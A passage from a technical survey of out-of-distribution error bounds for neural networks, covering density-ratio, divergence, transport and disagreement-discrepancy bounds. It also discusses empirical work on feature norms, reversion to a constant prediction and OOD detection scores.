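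Training the first layer can also invalidate random-feature error formulas, which usually rely on Gaussian equivalence, the property that replacing the features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance leaves the error unchanged. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) cites work showing that this equivalence fails after one gradient step on the first layer, for suitable step sizes. The error may then depend on more than the covariance of the shifted inputs.

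Two recent extensions keep the first layer fixed. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives an exact formula for random-feature regression under covariate shift at any time during gradient-flow training. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) calculates corrections for finite width and shows that the test error depends on how the features of training and test inputs vary together, not only on the training features.

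*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) computes the error after one step of feature learning, and Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove benign overfitting for trained ReLU networks with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. Both papers study error on the training distribution. There still seems to be no exact OOD error formula for a nonlinear network with trained features. Even for random features, the literature is small. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) identifies only two articles on the OOD error of random-feature ridge regression, which is a slight undercount.

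Experiments by Mallinar and colleagues suggest when the linear theory also applies to neural networks. They trained three-layer ReLU networks on 200 noisy examples until the training error was almost zero, then tested them on one shift that should reduce a linear interpolator's error and one that should increase it. With 2,000 input dimensions, the networks behaved as the linear theory predicts. With 20, both shifts increased the error, though the one expected to reduce it increased it less. The pattern was the same with hidden layers of 512 and 2,048 neurons, so it depended on the number of input dimensions relative to examples rather than the number of weights.

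ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 behaved like the 20-dimensional networks. Blur hurt the ResNets, although it helped the linear models. The full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, and most image classifiers likewise train on more examples than they have inputs. These classifiers are overparameterised in their weights but not high-dimensional in the sense these theorems require.

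## Bounds from the distance between training and test distributions

The exact error formulas hold only for a linear rule or a frozen first layer. An older family of bounds applies to any predictor, including a deep network with trained features, because these bounds don't depend on how the weights align. They assume instead that the shifted distribution $Q$ is close to the training distribution $P$, and their strength depends mostly on the measure of closeness. Some newer methods use a sample of test inputs to avoid part of this assumption.

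### A bounded density ratio

Let $\rho(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ be the ratio of the two input densities. Under covariate shift, the risk on $Q$ is a reweighted risk on $P$:

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb E_P\big[\rho(x)\,\mathcal L(f(x),y)\big].$$

*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) uses this identity for squared loss, but it holds for any loss. If $\rho(x)\le B$ everywhere and the loss is never negative, then $R_Q(f)\le B\,R_P(f)$. With $B=20$, an error rate of 1% on the training distribution implies an error rate of at most 20% on the test distribution.

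Suppose 5% of the training photographs show snow and all the test photographs do, with no other difference. Then $\rho$ is 20 on snowy scenes and 0 elsewhere. If a network has 1% error on the training distribution, its test error is exactly 20% when all its mistakes are on snowy scenes and 1% when they are spread evenly. The bound therefore can't be improved without knowing where the mistakes are. With two classes, the bound exceeds the 50% error of random guessing once the training-distribution error passes 2.5%.

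Many shifts have no finite $B$. For the 0–1 error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the alternative $R_Q\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_P[\rho^2]\,R_P}$, which needs only a finite second moment. If the training inputs are standard Gaussian and the shift adds a fixed vector $a$, this moment is $e^{\|a\|^2}$. When $\|a\|=1$, an error of 1% on the training distribution means an error of at most about 16% on the shifted one. But small changes in many coordinates can make the bound vacuous. If $a$ moves each of 784 coordinates by a tenth of a standard deviation, $\|a\|^2$ is 7.84 and the bound for the same 1% error is 504%.

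If $Q$ gives positive probability to a region where $P$ gives none, the ratio is infinite there and neither version applies. That region is the set $A$ in Zhao's argument, where the training data cannot determine the labels.

Training methods use the ratio too. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by $\rho$, which in the snow example means learning from about 50 of every 1,000 photographs. The ratio is usually unknown, and Lee and Ma note that the method is very sensitive to errors in estimating it. They analyse a doubly robust estimator, which adds a preliminary regression model $\hat f_0$ and unlabelled test inputs. It minimises

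$$\frac1{n_P}\sum_{i}\hat\rho(x_i)\Big[(y_i-f(x_i))^2-(\hat f_0(x_i)-f(x_i))^2\Big]+\frac1{n_Q}\sum_j\big(\hat f_0(x_j')-f(x_j')\big)^2,$$

where the $x_j'$ are the test inputs. If $\hat\rho$ is exact, the terms with $\hat f_0$ cancel on average. If $\hat f_0$ is exact, the bracket averages to the label noise, which does not depend on $f$, so errors in $\hat\rho$ do no harm. The two errors therefore multiply, and the main term in the bound on excess risk is four times their product, or 0.04 if each has a root mean square of 0.1.

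The sampling terms in this bound are much larger. With labels and outputs between $-1$ and 1, $\hat\rho$ up to 20, 95% confidence, and $n$ examples from each distribution, one of these terms alone is about $1{,}442/\sqrt n$. Always predicting zero has an excess risk of at most 1, and the term drops below 1 only when $n$ exceeds about 2.1 million.

### Divergence plus a joint error

A network may be unable to exploit some differences between $P$ and $Q$. If every function in a class $\mathcal H$ ignores colour, for instance, a change in colour cannot affect its predictions. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) therefore measure the shift only through the functions in $\mathcal H$:

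$$d=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_Q(h\ne h')-\Pr_P(h\ne h')\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in\mathcal H}\big[R_P(g)+R_Q(g)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the 0–1 error. The bound is $R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+d+\lambda$, and its proof takes one line. With $g$ the function that attains $\lambda$,

$$R_Q(h)\le R_Q(g)+\Pr_Q(h\ne g)\le R_Q(g)+\Pr_P(h\ne g)+d\le R_Q(g)+R_P(g)+R_P(h)+d.$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is small only if a single function in the class has low error on both distributions, and computing it requires test labels.

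Enlarging $\mathcal H$ lowers $\lambda$ but raises $d$. If the supports do not overlap and $\mathcal H$ contains every function, $\lambda$ can be 0 but $d$ is 1, so the bound is vacuous. With finite samples, overparameterised networks have a further problem because they can fit arbitrary labels. Two networks can agree on every training input in a sample and disagree on every test input, even when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The estimated $d$ is then 1 although the true value is 0. Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), add that maximising over all pairs of functions is intractable and the resulting bounds are usually vacuous in practice.

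A later bound by Zhao, des Combes and colleagues (2019) replaces $\lambda$ with the average difference between the training and test labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. Chen and Xia (2025) object in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the training rule is undefined where there are no training inputs, so this difference is arbitrary there.

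The theorem as printed is also too general, because it allows any class $\mathcal H$. Let $\mathcal H$ contain only the function that always outputs 0, and suppose the same labelling rule assigns label 1 to 10% of $P$ and 90% of $Q$. The divergence is 0 and the rule does not change, so the printed bound is 10%, but the error on $Q$ is 90%. The argument works only if the labelling rule belongs to $\mathcal H$. This is again more likely when the class is large, which tends to make the divergence large too.

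### Transport distance times a Lipschitz constant

The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1(P,Q)$ is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. Adding a vector $a$ to every input gives $W_1=\|a\|$, which is 2.8 for the 784-coordinate shift above. This distance is finite whether or not the supports overlap. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its averages under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $L\,W_1$.

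The bound by Chen and Xia combines this with a term for the labels:

$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+L_hL'_{\ell}\,S_{\text{Cov}}+L_\ell\,S_{\text{Cpt}}.$$

$S_{\text{Cov}}$ is the transport cost, $L_h$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, and $L'_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ are the loss's Lipschitz constants with respect to the prediction and the label. The transport plan pairs each training input with a test input, and $S_{\text{Cpt}}$ is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. $S_{\text{Cpt}}$ can be positive even under covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same. For example, if the label is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and all training inputs are at $-0.1$ and all test inputs at $0.1$, then every pair has different labels and $S_{\text{Cpt}}=1$.

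The weak point is usually $L_h$. The product of spectral norms in the trivial bound on the output also bounds $L_h$ from above, because ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. If the product is 5 and the transport distance is 0.1, the first shift term allows the logistic loss to rise by 0.5, most of the way from zero to the chance level of 0.69. Training can also force $L_h$ up. If two inputs with opposite labels are 0.5 apart and both have margin 1, $L_h$ is at least 4. Chen and Xia acknowledge that the constants of large modern networks remain hard to analyse, and suggest applying the bound to a network's features, where only a simple final classifier remains. The distance then depends on the trained network, as does the condition in Kang and colleagues' theorem.

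### DataShifts and its need for test labels

The optimal plan for $W_1$ may not be unique, which would leave $S_{\text{Cpt}}$ ambiguous. Chen and Xia therefore use entropic optimal transport, which adds $\beta$ times the relative entropy between the plan and a fully random pairing to the quantity being minimised. For $\beta>0$ the plan is unique, but the minimum can be above zero even when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. If both are uniform on the same two points, one unit apart, the minimum at $\beta=0.2$ is 0.137.

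The DataShifts algorithm estimates both terms from samples. The transport cost between two samples overestimates the cost between their distributions, because even independent samples from the same distribution are far apart in high dimensions. With $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions, this bias falls only as $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data. To correct for this, DataShifts splits each sample in two and subtracts the squared distances within each distribution from those between the distributions.

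The guarantee for this corrected estimate assumes $\beta=0$, while the guarantee for $S_{\text{Cpt}}$ requires $\beta>0$, so no value of $\beta$ satisfies both. When $\beta$ is positive, the correction also removes part of the cost in the theorem, so the result is an estimate of the bound and might fall below it.

The 2025 experiment used 9,000 enzyme variants from 180 families. Chen and Xia trained a three-layer network on the largest family, using 20 input features to predict the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure, and tested it on the other 179. In their scatter plot, the estimated bounds followed the test errors closely, but it is hard to tell from the plot how often the bound held. The sampling theory does not cover the experiment. For an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ in 20 dimensions, it requires more than an unspecified constant times $\varepsilon^{-22}$ examples. At $\varepsilon=0.5$,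 $\varepsilon^{-22}$ is over four million, while the families average 50 variants.

The successor paper, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), keeps the same bound and adds tests on image features. On ColoredMNIST, a set of digits whose colours shift, the bound tracked the test error during training. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the bound was looser but still moved with the error within each run. In a repeat of the enzyme test, with 60 training families and 120 test families, most of the bound came from $S_{\text{Cpt}}$, and the paper attributes the models' failure on new families to this term.

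Label noise inflates that term because DataShifts compares single labels instead of label distributions. If a random 10% of binary labels are wrong, it calculates a difference of about 0.18 even when there is no shift.

DataShifts also needs labelled examples from the test distribution, which can be used to measure the test error directly. With 100 such examples, the true error rate is at most 12 percentage points above the measured one with 95% confidence, under any kind of shift. The algorithm is therefore more useful for finding out why a network fails (different inputs or different labels) than for bounding its error.

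### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg bound the error of a finished classifier $\hat h$ using unlabelled test inputs. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as

$$\Delta(h,h')=\Pr_Q(h\ne h')-\Pr_P(h\ne h').$$

If $y^*$ is the true labelling rule, then $R_Q(\hat h)=R_P(\hat h)+\Delta(\hat h,y^*)$ by definition. The last term is unknown, so they train a second classifier, the critic $h'$, to agree with $\hat h$ on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. Their one unproved condition is that

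$$\Delta(\hat h,y^*)\le\Delta(\hat h,h').$$

In words, the critic must find a labelling at least as damaging as the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error is then at most

$$\hat R_P(\hat h)+\hat\Delta(\hat h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}},$$

where the hats mark values measured on held-out samples of size $n_P$ and $n_Q$.

For example, if the training-distribution error is 5% and the critic disagrees with $\hat h$ on 2% of training inputs and 30% of test inputs, the first two terms add up to 33%. With 1,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta=0.01$, the sampling term adds 11 points, for a bound of 44%.

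Unlike Ben-David and colleagues' divergence, this measure fixes one of the two functions, $\hat h$, and restricts the other, the critic. The restriction is essential because a critic as flexible as an overparameterised network could agree with $\hat h$ on all training inputs and disagree on nearly all test inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics whose only input is the classifier's internal features or its logits (the raw scores for each class). A critic could minimise some of the training losses used in earlier work while still agreeing with $\hat h$, so they instead use a convex loss that penalises agreement.

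As they point out, the condition is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. Assuming it is close to assuming the conclusion, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. They tested it on 11 image datasets with several training methods. The table pools results from all the shifts but lists domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that differ between training and test inputs, separately. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was within the bound, and the gap is the mean absolute difference between predicted and actual accuracy.

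| Critic's inputs | Coverage, ordinary training | Gap | Coverage, domain-adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 100% | 28 points | 100% | 19 points |
| Logits | 98.9% | 15 points | 75.0% | 9 points |
| Logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 9 points | 43.3% | 6 points |

Four existing methods for predicting test accuracy had smaller gaps under ordinary training, between 7 and 11 points, but their coverage was only 10% to 29%. These methods are designed to give accurate estimates rather than conservative ones. Even after tuning for higher coverage, they fell somewhat short of the target on held-out datasets and had larger gaps than the logit bound.

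A critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ yields a rule that tells training inputs from test inputs with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$, or 70% if $\Delta=0.4$. The failures after domain-adversarial training occur because the training removes the features such a rule needs. The critic then finds little disagreement, but the classifier's errors can remain. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this from the condition before looking at the results, which is an advantage over methods whose failures can't be predicted.

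### A learner that may refuse

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject a shift instead of assuming that it is small. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and either rejects or outputs a function $h$. Write $E_P$ and $E_Q$ for the root-mean-square errors on the two distributions. Whatever the test inputs are, with high probability an accepted function satisfies

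$$E_Q(h)\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}E_P(f)+\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\big[E_P(f')+E_Q(f')\big]+\varepsilon.$$

The learner must also accept with high probability when the training and test input distributions are identical. It may reject any shift, even a harmless one.

The method represents each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs drawn from both distributions. It then checks whether the covariance of these features on test inputs is close to that on training inputs in every direction. If the features don't vary much more in any direction at test time, then, as in linear regression, an error in the weights can't add much more to the loss on test inputs than on training inputs. A rise in the variance in one direction from 0.001 to 0.1, as in the earlier regression example, would lead to rejection.

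The middle term is again Ben-David and colleagues' joint error, and the learner cannot detect when it is large. For example, if the inputs do not change but every label switches between $+1$ and $-1$, the learner accepts and its error is 2. The guarantee still holds because the joint error is also 2. If some function in $\mathcal F$ fits both distributions exactly, the guarantee reduces to $\varepsilon$.

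The theorems cover networks of any fixed depth with Lipschitz activations, including ReLU and sigmoid, provided the parameters are bounded and the training inputs have light enough tails. They assume nothing about the test inputs, but the test labels must have a bounded moment of order above 2, a condition the paper proves necessary.

For training inputs in the unit ball that satisfy a condition on their higher moments, the running time is polynomial for one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. For a single ReLU neuron, it is proportional to $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is about $10^{30}$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$ if the hidden constant is 1. This is polynomial in the dimension $d$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $1/\log d$ (the paper's introduction reverses this inequality). For deeper networks with general Lipschitz activations, the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

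The learner fits its output by a form of polynomial regression, so the guarantee covers a function that competes with the best network in the class, not a network trained by gradient descent.

### Quadratic networks beyond the training support

None of these methods can certify an overparameterised network on unseen regions without test data or a transport bound. Xu, Bastani and Bastani (2021), in *Robust Generalization of Quadratic Neural Networks via Function Identification*, do so by assuming a form for the true function. Their network is

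$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^k(\theta_j\cdot x)^2=x^{\mathsf T}\Phi x,\qquad \Phi=\sum_j\theta_j\theta_j^{\mathsf T},$$

and the width $k$ can be much larger than the input dimension $d$. Many sets of weights give the same $\Phi$, so the data cannot identify the weights. They can still identify $\Phi$, which determines the output everywhere.

Assume that the true function is also a quadratic network, with matrix $\Phi^*$. Let $D=\Phi-\Phi^*$, and assume that the training inputs satisfy $\mathbb E_P(x^{\mathsf T}Dx)^2\ge\alpha\|D\|_F^2$ for every symmetric $D$. The left side is the excess risk on the training distribution, $\mathcal E_P$. Since $|x^{\mathsf T}Dx|\le\|x\|^2\|D\|_F$,

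$$\big(f_\theta(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2\;\le\;\frac{\|x\|^4}{\alpha}\,\mathcal E_P\qquad\text{for every input }x.$$

This is a slightly sharper form of the paper's inequality. If each coordinate of the training inputs is uniform between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, the paper shows $\alpha=1/180$. In ten dimensions, no training input is longer than 1.58. For an input of length 2, the squared error is at most 2,880 times $\mathcal E_P$, so a root-mean-square training error of 0.001 guarantees an error below 0.054.

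The paper's bound on $\mathcal E_P$ is much less useful. With ten dimensions, $\|\Phi\|_F$ and $\|\Phi^*\|_F$ at most 1, no label noise and 95% confidence, the guarantee it gives at length 2 is vacuous until the training set has about 30 trillion examples. Yet $\Phi$ has only 55 free entries, so 55 typical noise-free examples would determine it exactly. The bound is loose because it relies on a general-purpose sampling argument. In practice, one would estimate $\mathcal E_P$ on held-out data.

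If the training inputs lie in a subspace, as in Melamed and colleagues' theorem, $\alpha$ is 0 and there is no guarantee. The guarantee depends just as much on the assumed form of the true function. If the true function is $t^2$ only up to $t=1$ and then continues in a straight line, a quadratic network that fits the training range perfectly predicts 100 at $t=10$ instead of 19. The ReLU network makes the reverse mistake on $t^2$. The paper extends its result to ReLU networks only for a restricted subclass, whose weight vectors all have length one.

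### What each bound requires, and when

| Bound | Knowledge of the shift | Test data | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | An upper limit $B$ | None if $B$ is known | Same labelling rule |
| Divergence | Divergence over the class | Unlabelled inputs | Small joint error |
| Transport distance | Distance and label differences | Labelled examples, for DataShifts | Known Lipschitz constant |
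| Disagreement discrepancy | None in advance | Unlabelled inputs | Critic at least as damaging as the truth |
| Testable learning | None in advance | Unlabelled inputs, during training | Small joint error |
| Quadratic network | Maximum input length | None | True function is quadratic |

A guarantee before deployment requires either the assumed form of the quadratic result or outside knowledge of the shift, which is sometimes available. For example, a developer who knows that a car will meet the same kinds of scene as in training, but in different proportions, can calculate $B$ from those proportions. Images from a new scanner may lie entirely outside the training support, so a limit on how far each image moves is a more realistic assumption. Whether the bound is useful then depends on the Lipschitz constant.

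Disagreement discrepancy is the only method here whose coverage has been measured on trained deep networks, and it requires no knowledge of their weights. But it requires a sample of test inputs, and its bound holds only for the distribution they came from. A bound computed from photographs of snow does not apply to photographs of fog, so each new shift requires a new sample and critic.

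## Measurements of outputs and internal features on shifted data

If shifted inputs reliably had small components along the dominant directions, bounds based on a network's weights would not need a new sample of test inputs for every shift. Theorem 4.1 assumes that these components are small but does not prove it, so the evidence has to come from trained networks. Kang and colleagues published the most direct measurements in 2023 and 2024, using small and mid-sized models such as ResNet-50 (about 26 million parameters) and the language model DistilBERT (about 66 million). Most of the shifts they tried fit the assumption, but two did not, and research on detecting OOD inputs has found many more exceptions.

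### Distance from the optimal constant solution

The experiments used eight training datasets. The synthetic shifts are corruptions of CIFAR10 photographs and blur on UTKFace, a set of face photographs for estimating age. The natural shifts include sketches and artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, furniture in clip art instead of product photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, new subclasses of familiar animals and objects, and Amazon reviews by new users.

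Classifiers used cross-entropy loss, and models that predicted the reward for each possible answer used squared error. For numerical labels such as age, the network predicted the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and training maximised the likelihood of the true value under that distribution.

Kang and colleagues then calculated two numbers for each test set. The first, the OOD score, measures how easily a simple model can tell the test inputs from the training inputs. For images, this model is a linear classifier on features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and the score is the average probability it assigns to test inputs of coming from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot separate the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The second number is the distance between the network's predictions and the OCS. For reward models this is a mean squared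 difference, and for the others it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With ten equally common classes, the divergence is $\log 10\approx2.30$ for a fully confident prediction and 0 for a uniform one.

Predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS) on test sets with higher OOD scores, and this trend was fairly consistent across datasets, losses and architectures. Shrinking outputs could explain the trend in classification, but they would not alone explain why Gaussian models trained on MNIST and CIFAR10 predicted a larger standard deviation as the shift grew.

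Amazon, the only text dataset, provides weaker evidence. To amplify the shift, its test set was restricted to reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could bring the predictions closer to the OCS even if the new users made no difference. Comparing these reviews with misclassified reviews by the original users would have separated the two effects.

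The paper also describes how a test set that contains only one kind of training input can have a high OOD score although the network handles it well. In the earlier snow example, snow appears in 5% of the training photographs and all of the test photographs. Even the best possible discriminator then gives each snowy photograph a probability of $1/1.05$ of being a test input, so the OOD score is 0.95 although the network saw plenty of snowy photographs in training.

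The paper also acknowledges that the distance to the OCS is comparable between test sets only if they have similar label frequencies. Suppose 90% of the training labels are "cat" and 10% are "dog", and a network is always right and fully confident. Its divergence from the OCS is 0.11 on a cat and 2.30 on a dog, which averages 0.33 on the training mixture. On a test set of cats the average falls to 0.11, so the network appears to revert to the OCS even though it is just as confident as before.

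### Feature norms and alignment inside the network

To find out why the predictions converge, Kang and colleagues examined a four-layer network on rotated MNIST digits and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 images with added noise. Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the features that enter layer $i$. For each layer they calculated

$$\frac{\mathbb E_{P_{\text{OOD}}}\|W_i\phi_i(x)\|^2}{\mathbb E_{P_{\text{train}}}\|W_i\phi_i(x)\|^2}.$$

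In the later layers, this ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell further with each layer. Rotating a digit barely changes the length of the input vector, so on MNIST the loss of signal must arise inside the network.

A second measurement comes closer to testing the alignment assumption. At one layer $j$ of each network, they projected the features onto the top singular directions $V_{\text{top}}$ of the weight matrix and calculated the share of the squared length that remained:

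$$\frac{\|V_{\text{top}}^{\mathsf T}\phi_j(x)\|^2}{\|\phi_j(x)\|^2}.$$

This share also fell as the shift grew, so the features of shifted inputs move away from the directions to which the weights respond most strongly, as the assumption requires.

A falling share is still much weaker than the theorem's condition, which requires a small component along a single direction, whereas $V_{\text{top}}$ contains several. The share can also fall without the component becoming small enough. If features of length 1 had 90% of their squared length along the dominant direction in training and 60% after the shift, the component would fall only from 0.95 to 0.77. With $C_0=5$ and a matrix of exactly rank one, the repaired bound is below the smallest training margin only if the component is under 0.2, or 4% of the squared length.

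The falling share also suggests that the earlier layers are not close to rank one. The rank-one matrix with rows $(2,4)$ and $(1,2)$ sends every input to a multiple of $(2,1)$. It maps the unit vectors along $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$ to feature vectors that point in the same direction, with lengths 5 and about 3.5. If every layer had rank one, and each layer's output direction matched the next layer's dominant direction, the share would be 100% in every later layer for every input. Shifted inputs would differ only in the length of their features. A share that varies with the shift means the earlier layers also pass on signal outside their dominant directions.

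Finally, Kang and colleagues measured the constant output that remains when the signal has faded. They set the features at a late layer to zero and calculated the output that the remaining biases produce. It closely matched the OCS for both the cross-entropy and the reward models. The cross-entropy match is a weak test because the ten classes are about equally common, so the OCS is nearly uniform and biases of zero would also give a uniform prediction. The reward-model match is more convincing because the OCS is much lower for every class than for abstaining, a difference that training has to build into the biases. This is better evidence than Proposition 4.2, which establishes only the sign of a single bias.

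The trends in feature norm and alignment also appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions. The trends were similar in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither, so the shrinkage evidently does not depend on layer normalisation, which provably limits how far outputs can grow.

The paper also tests the abstention task on four image datasets, with rewards of $+1$ for a correct answer, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The reward models abstained more often as the shift grew and earned higher rewards than ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained. The reward models also came fairly close to a reference method that calibrates its confidence on the shifted data. Under these rewards, naming a class has a positive expected reward only if the probability of being right is above 80%, so a natural baseline is an ordinary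 classifier that abstains below 80% confidence. The paper uses such a threshold only in the reference method, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain requires predicting rewards.

### Adversarial digits and noisy faces

The first exception is an MNIST classifier on adversarial digits. Kang and colleagues made these with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel's value by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. The discriminator scored the altered digits as more OOD than ordinary test digits, but the network's predictions on them were further from the OCS. The altered digits' features were also longer throughout the network, the reverse of the pattern for rotated digits.

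The paper suggests that the attack aligns the features more closely with the weights. In a linear model with 784 pixels and Gaussian weights, the attack's step changes the output about 22 times as much as a typical random step of the same length, close to the factor of 28 for the worst possible direction.

An attack on a correctly classified digit first lowers its margin, so a very small step should bring the prediction closer to the OCS. Since the predictions ended up further from the OCS on average, many of the steps probably moved the digit past the uncertain region to a confident wrong answer.

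The second exception occurred without an attacker, when age-estimation networks were tested on faces with impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. Their predictions moved further from the OCS as the noise and the OOD score increased, whereas on blurred faces they reverted to the OCS. In the internal layer that the paper examines, feature norms fell with blur and rose with noise.

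The networks also predicted higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues are unsure of the cause, but suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Impulse noise would strengthen that signal by adding texture, and blur would weaken it by removing fine texture. If this is right, noise shifts the input along a direction that the weights use to estimate age.

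Both exceptions satisfy the split bound, which is large for these inputs because $|u\cdot x|$ is large. But they show that a more unfamiliar input does not always have a smaller component along the dominant directions. The two kinds of damaged face came from the same dataset, and a developer could not have predicted from an OOD score alone which kind would raise the feature norms. That prediction requires knowing what the network responds to and whether the shift adds or removes it.

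### How often unfamiliar images produce smaller outputs

Researchers studying OOD detection have tested a related claim on many more images. A detector scores each input and flags those that look unfamiliar. The usual benchmarks contain classes absent from training, so the classifier has no correct label to give, unlike under covariate shift. But several popular scores measure the size or confidence of the classifier's output, so their detection accuracy indicates how often unfamiliar inputs produce weaker outputs.

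The energy score, for example, is $\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$. It is high when at least one class has a high score. The standard measure of a detector is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) compares detectors for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The energy score has an average AUC of 89.5% on images far from the training classes and 75.9% on images close to them. So when a close unfamiliar image is compared with an ordinary one, the unfamiliar image has the higher energy score about a quarter of the time. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images also accepts 69% of the close unfamiliar ones.

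Energy is an imperfect measure of output size because adding a constant to every class score raises it without changing any probability. The largest softmax probability avoids this problem and gives similar results, 85.2% for far images and 76.0% for close ones.

*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports that the norm, or length, of the last features also works remarkably well as a detection score on its own, and suggests that this is a result of training. In a classifier without a bias, longer features make predictions more confident, which increases the loss when those predictions are wrong. With logistic loss, a mistake with a margin of $-4$ has a loss of 4.02, but the loss is only 0.91 if the features are a tenth as long. Training therefore encourages short features for ambiguous inputs. Unfamiliar images that resemble these inputs would then tend to have short features too.

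Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that such scores work because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. On their account, images with small feature norms activate fewer features strongly. The detector would then miss an unknown animal photographed next to a familiar dog, because the dog produces all the usual activations. *COSTARR* (2025) attributes this weakness to small classifier weights, which attenuate some features before they reach the class scores. A score calculated from the output alone therefore loses evidence that those features contained.

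New classes that closely resemble the training classes cause the opposite failure, in which the network mistakes them for training classes with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the familiarity trap. In the split bound, images from these new classes have a large component along directions that separate the known classes.

Low rank can even hide a shift. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that training on images from a single domain, such as one kind of medical scan, compresses a network's features into a low-rank subspace that separates the classes and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain. The rank-one matrix above also hides some shifts, because a shifted input with the same component along $(1,2)$ as a training input produces the same features.

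*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a proof that such training removes all information about the domain from the features, assuming that training keeps only what the labels require. Formally, the mutual information between domain features and learned features is zero. However, if every training image has the same domain features, this mutual information is zero for any representation, including the raw pixels. The result explains a failure on a new domain only if the information is also lost for images from outside the training domain. The detection failures are an empirical finding and do not depend on the proof.

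### What the residual component contains

The split bound treats the residual component as a nuisance whose size it must limit, but several studies have examined what that component contains. Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don't forget the nullspace!*, found that data from new domains can lie in the nullspace of the features learned from the training data, meaning the directions those features leave unused. They observed this in networks trained on rotated digits, PACS and three other image collections. Their results are independent evidence of the drift that Kang and colleagues measured.

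They describe it as a cause of failure, though, not as a source of caution. When they projected the intermediate features onto the directions most useful for training accuracy, performance on the new domains improved consistently. Removing the residual could change the predictions only if later layers used it, so the residual weights in these networks must affect the output. The term $\sqrt{r^2-1}$ in the split bound therefore represents a real source of error.

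Zöngür and colleagues apply the split to the last weight matrix of a classifier. They divide its singular directions into a decisive group, which has most of the influence on the class scores, and an insignificant group. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 directions have no effect on the scores. The features still vary strongly along the insignificant directions, and this variation helps identify unfamiliar images.

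Their method, ActSub, combines two scores. One is the average cosine similarity between the insignificant part of an image's features and those of the most similar training images. The other is an energy score calculated from the decisive part after rescaling its activations. The table gives the average AUC for the same ResNet-50.

| Score | Close to training classes | Far from training classes |
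|---|---|---|
| Energy of the whole output | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Cosine similarity, decisive part | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| Cosine similarity, all features | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Cosine similarity, insignificant part | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| ActSub | 84.2% | 97.0% |

For images far from the training classes, the insignificant part alone does better than all the features together, and the decisive part does worst. The paper's explanation, which partly contradicts the alignment assumption, is that cross-entropy training moves features towards the directions of the known classes. The features of unfamiliar images also move towards these directions, so familiar and unfamiliar images have similar features in the decisive directions.

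Changing the insignificant directions does not directly reduce the loss, and the paper compares them to the features of a random network. The comparison is only approximate, because the significant and insignificant directions both come from the same earlier layers, which training does change. The residual is also not a reliable signal by itself. In MobileNetV2, a smaller image classifier, its AUC averaged 76.2% and was only 64.8% on photographs of places.

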